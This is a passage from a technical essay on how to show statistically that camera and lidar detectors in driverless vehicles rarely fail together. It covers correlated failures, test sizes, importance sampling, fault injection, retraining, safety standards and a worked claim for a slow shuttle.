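A large c can also be hard to notice. At a failure rate of one in 77,000, a phi correlation of only 0.01 corresponds to a c of nearly 800. The test can't detect this because, in 230,000 hours, a subsystem that fails once in 77,000 hours would miss about three dangers, far too few to measure its overlap with another subsystem.

Slowing down can reduce the harm from ghosts, which are detections of objects that aren't there, in bad weather. A lidar that has trouble in fog would report that driving fast is dangerous, so the car would slow down, and braking for a ghost at low speed does little harm. This works if the car detects that its view has deteriorated, but it doesn't help when two subsystems miss a pedestrian on a clear day.

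Weast makes a similar argument with two subsystems. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, he multiplies the rates and gets one joint failure in 100 million hours. He overstates how much driving the direct test would take, because 10 million hours at 30 miles an hour is 300 million miles, not the 30 billion he gives. His result also depends on the unit of time. It is the chance that both subsystems fail within the same hour, and multiplying rates per second would have given one joint failure in 360 billion hours for the same sensors. Even for independent channels, the multiplication only makes sense for failures on the same demand.

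### Testing one channel on the other's failures

A developer can avoid assuming independence by collecting the demands on which channel A fails and running channel B on them:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails | A fails)

This multiplication is always valid because the last factor includes the effect of everything the channels share. Suppose A is known to fail once in 1,000 demands. The table shows what three claims about the pair would require at 95% confidence if B never fails in the test.

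| Claim about the pair | Share of A's failures on which B may fail | Failures of A to collect | Demands needed to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300 | 300,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 million |

The last column is the same as for a direct test of the pair, so this method saves no testing by itself. It can still be useful if years of earlier testing have produced many failures of A. The developer can also still use the test to estimate the pair's failure rate if A and B fail together. If B fails on six of the 300, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that B fails on less than about 4% of A's failures, and so that the pair fails less than about once in 25,000 demands.

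To find A's failures, developers need a source of correct answers other than disagreement between A and B, such as human annotators who haven't seen either channel's output. Labelling is expensive, so they might look only at images on which the two channels disagree. They would then never see the images on which both wrongly report a clear road, and B would seem to catch everything that A misses.

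### Searching for failures on purpose

The method takes less time if developers can find A's failures faster than they occur in ordinary use, for example by driving at night or staging difficult scenes. But these failures may not be representative of those in ordinary use.

Suppose 90% of a camera channel's failures in ordinary use involve people in unusual postures, and 10% involve people in fog. The lidar channel fails on 0.5% of the posture cases and 20% of the fog cases, so it fails on 2.45% of the camera's failures overall. Developers who collect 300 camera failures by asking actors to crouch and crawl would expect to see one or two joint failures. They would have a 22% chance of seeing none and wrongly claiming a rate below 1%. Developers who collected all their failures in fog would estimate the rate at about 20%, roughly eight times its true value.

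They can correct for this by weighting each kind of failure by its share in ordinary use, a form of importance sampling. Betschinske and colleagues report that the method is common in simulated driving tests, but they found no one who had used it to shorten tests on real roads. A chosen route differs from ordinary driving in many ways at once, such as its bends, traffic and weather, and it is hard to calculate how much more often the route produces each combination. The correction also can't account for kinds of failure that the search never found.

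Even with weighting, the developers need many examples of the common kinds. If they collect 150 posture cases and see no joint failures, the lidar's failure rate on such cases could still be as high as 2%. With a weight of 90%, posture cases alone could then account for joint failures on up to 1.8% of the camera's failures.

Searching for images on which a network is unsure is particularly risky. In the pairs of networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested, errors were least correlated when the networks were unsure, so this search would mostly find the failures that the other channel is most likely to catch.

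For a known condition, developers can reduce testing further by estimating separately how often the condition occurs and how often the system fails in it. Betschinske and colleagues describe this method for emergency braking. If 1% of encounters with pedestrians happen in fog, 3,000 foggy encounters without a joint failure show that fog contributes less than one joint failure per 100,000 encounters. Collecting the same evidence in ordinary driving would take 300,000 encounters. Developers still have to test the other 99% of encounters and establish how common fog is. Because either estimate could be wrong, two estimates at 95% confidence again support only 90% confidence in their product.

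### Planted faults

In fault injection, testers damage part of a system to see how the rest reacts. They might black out part of a camera image, delay the lidar data or flip a bit in a network's weights. This is a good way to check that an alarm works, that a voter handles a missing channel correctly, or that a known shared cause has the expected effect.

Fault injection is a poor way to estimate how often two channels fail together, because planted faults may differ from natural ones. Suppose testers black out the part of the camera image that contains a person, and the lidar detects the person in all 1,000 trials. This shows that the lidar fails in fewer than 0.3% of such cases. But the camera's real failures may often involve people in dark coats at night, and dark cloth can also return too little laser light. If the lidar misses 10% of these people, its failure rate for them is more than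 30 times the limit found in the test.

The software experiments already give reason for caution about planted faults, because Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation between programs only where researchers had planted the faults. Bloomfield and colleagues cite work by Peter Popov and Lorenzo Strigini on the limits of fault injection for systems in which one part checks another, and think these limits may also apply to driverless vehicles. Developers could make planted faults more realistic by copying them from failures in the field, but they would need those failures first.

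### After retraining

Evidence about a pair of networks applies only to the versions the developers tested, because retraining can introduce new errors, as the TIGARS project found.

If the lidar channel catches all 300 of the camera network's known failures, that result supports a claim that the lidar fails on less than 1% of the network's failures. If retraining then fixes 200 of the 300, the remaining 100 support only a claim of less than 3% for the retrained network. Even that claim assumes that the 100 are typical of the retrained network's failures, which is unlikely because they include none of its new mistakes. The developers therefore need a fresh sample of its failures as well as the old list.

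Developers also need to keep the failures used for training separate from those used for testing. Training the lidar channel on the camera's failures is a sensible way to make the channels complement each other, but if the same failures are used to test it, the lidar channel may pass because it has memorised them.

### What standards and regulators ask for

The main safety standards give credit for diversity but leave the hardest part, showing that the channels rarely fail together, to the developer's judgement.

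The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 gives credit for diversity in two ways. Diversity improves the score on the checklist that sets the beta factor, and two sufficiently independent elements can together count as one level better at avoiding systematic faults than either alone. The standard predates modern neural networks. Its software tables list using artificial intelligence to correct faults as not recommended above the lowest safety level, but they give no method for judging a trained detector.

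ISO 26262, the standard for faults in road vehicles' electronics, requires developers to analyze dependent failures, including those with a shared cause, such as a common power supply, and those in which one element's failure causes another's. Its 2018 edition has no specific rules for trained networks. As Alcaide and colleagues noted, it also has no method for measuring whether two channels are diverse enough. The standard lets developers split a strict requirement between two independent elements, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* concludes from its example that each channel must keep its original integrity level even with redundancy.

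ISO 21448 comes closest to the argument for multiplying failure probabilities. According to Betschinske and colleagues, an annex allows developers to set easier test targets for each of several redundant channels if any one of them is enough for safety and they share no failure modes. Taken literally, this condition is nearly impossible for learned detectors to meet, because any two will probably both miss the same person eventually. The alternative is to include the dependence in the statistics. Betschinske and colleagues cite a model that does this for sensors, but it still needs a value for the correlation. They add that a fully independent channel for a function as complex as emergency braking is usually neither affordable nor desirable, so developers can mostly use independent channels only for parts of a function.

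Newer documents deal with learned components directly, though with less authority. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses redundancy, diverse models and supervision by conventional software as ways to make AI safer, but as a technical report it imposes no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts the approach of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles and covers how developers choose and check their data. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper sets out "learning assurance", which covers the data, the training and the checks on the finished model. The agency followed it with a first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025.

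In 2023, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission widened its policy on diverse backups to let applicants use risk analysis to justify other measures against common-cause failures. The commission also sponsored a scoring method, NUREG/CR-7007 (2010), which scores two systems on their differences in aspects such as design, manufacturer, function and input signals, and compares the total with those of earlier nuclear and non-nuclear systems. The commission's review guidance warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that applicants should not rely on it alone.

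A score like this measures how differently developers built two channels, not how differently the channels fail. Two neural networks with different architectures and developers, for example, would score well even if they shared most of their mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini make the same distinction when they call a choice such as using two programming languages a "diversity-seeking decision", because developers control the decision but usually don't know its effect.

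### Advice from the TIGARS project

The TIGARS project ended with five recommendations, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, also published as guidance for the car industry:

1. Those responsible for a vehicle or service should agree on a strategy for diversity and weigh its benefits against the extra complexity and the additional openings for attackers.
2. Designers should use diversity to reduce the trust they place in any one learned component. They should not assume independence, and should base their view of the failure correlation on experimental data where possible.
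3. Developers can vary the software tools, the network architectures and the training data, and they should keep the testing team separate from the development team.
4. They should consider dividing the operating conditions into areas with different kinds of difficulty, and evaluate whether ensembles and voting help.
5. They should check after retraining whether new errors have created new dangers.

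This advice is sound, but some of the measures are more useful than others. A new architecture alone changes little. Sensors from different manufacturers, the example in the second recommendation, help less with fog than sensors that work differently. The words "where possible" are also too permissive, because a developer with no data on the correlation has no basis for claiming a particular benefit.

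Bloomfield and colleagues summarise experiments on ordinary software as showing that adding a second, diverse program makes failures 10 to 100 times rarer on average. Applying this figure to neural networks would be a mistake. Even for ResNet-50 and ALIGN, the most diverse pair in the main ImageNet comparison, the rate at which both models were wrong was only about half of either model's own error rate.

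### A claim for a two-channel obstacle detector

Take a slow shuttle on private roads, much like the TIGARS golf cart. A camera network looks for people and vehicles. A separate lidar channel looks for anything solid in the shuttle's path, whatever it is, and either channel can apply the brakes. The developers might make this claim:

*When a person is in the shuttle's path, in clear air and at no more than 15 kilometres an hour, both channels miss that person less than once in 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence.*

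The claim is modest enough to test directly. The test requires 30,000 separate encounters without a joint miss, which would take 150 days at 200 encounters a day. If the camera misses one person in 1,000, it will miss about 30 during the test, and the lidar must detect all of them. Two joint misses would weaken the claim to about one in 4,800. The developers never multiply the channels' failure rates, so they don't need to assume that the channels fail independently.

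The 30,000 encounters are evidence only about conditions like those of the test, so the developers also list the causes that could make both channels fail. Littlewood and Strigini suggest matching each measure to the kind of mistake it addresses, whether in the high-level design, the detailed implementation, or the underlying equipment and tools. Differences in the high-level design tend to produce differences at the lower levels, but not the reverse, so the table starts with the high-level design.

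| Shared cause | Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis leaves out a danger | A separate team writes a second analysis | A list of every difference and how the teams settled it |
| The labelling rule leaves out some people | The lidar channel reacts to solid objects and doesn't use the camera's labels | Separate results for wheelchair users, children and people lying down |
| The training data have the same gaps | The teams collect data at different sites | Joint misses at a third site that neither team used |
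| Fog weakens both sensors | A separate visibility meter stops the shuttle | Tests of the meter in real fog, including patchy fog |
| Dark clothing is hard for both sensors at night | The shuttle uses headlights and drives more slowly | Night encounters with people in dark coats |
| A clock or mounting error shifts the data | Each sensor has its own clock, and the shuttle checks both against fixed landmarks | Planted delays and rotations, with the time until the alarm |
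| A compiler or chip fault affects both channels | The channels use different chips and tools | Each channel's outputs on reference data, compared with a trusted run |
| The brake controller ignores a command | A short, simple program combines the channels | Formal checks, and tests with one channel disconnected |

The clock and mounting checks deserve particular attention, because Possenti and colleagues warn that a network can't correct a calibration error just by giving one sensor more weight.

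In the last column, the results at a third site are more convincing than the list of differences between two hazard analyses, because they show directly how often the channels fail together there, while the list shows only that two teams looked for hazards. None of these rows justifies reducing the 30,000 encounters. Littlewood and Rushby's method, which multiplies one channel's failure rate by the probability that the other is imperfect, doesn't apply either, because a lidar channel that has to recognise every solid object is too complex for anyone to believably claim it is perfect.

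The developers also need a separate limit on false alarms, since either channel can stop the shuttle. They have to repeat the test if they retrain the camera network, change the lidar or move the shuttle to a site with different kinds of people or obstacles.

Even if the developer proves the claim, it may not be good enough. Ten shuttles that each meet three people in their path a day would have 30 encounters a day in total. If joint misses were as frequent as the claim allows, both channels would miss the same person about once a year. That might be acceptable if the shuttle moves at walking pace and has a bumper that stops it on contact. At 15 kilometres an hour it probably isn't, and showing that joint misses are ten times rarer would take 300,000 encounters, or more than four years at the same rate of testing.
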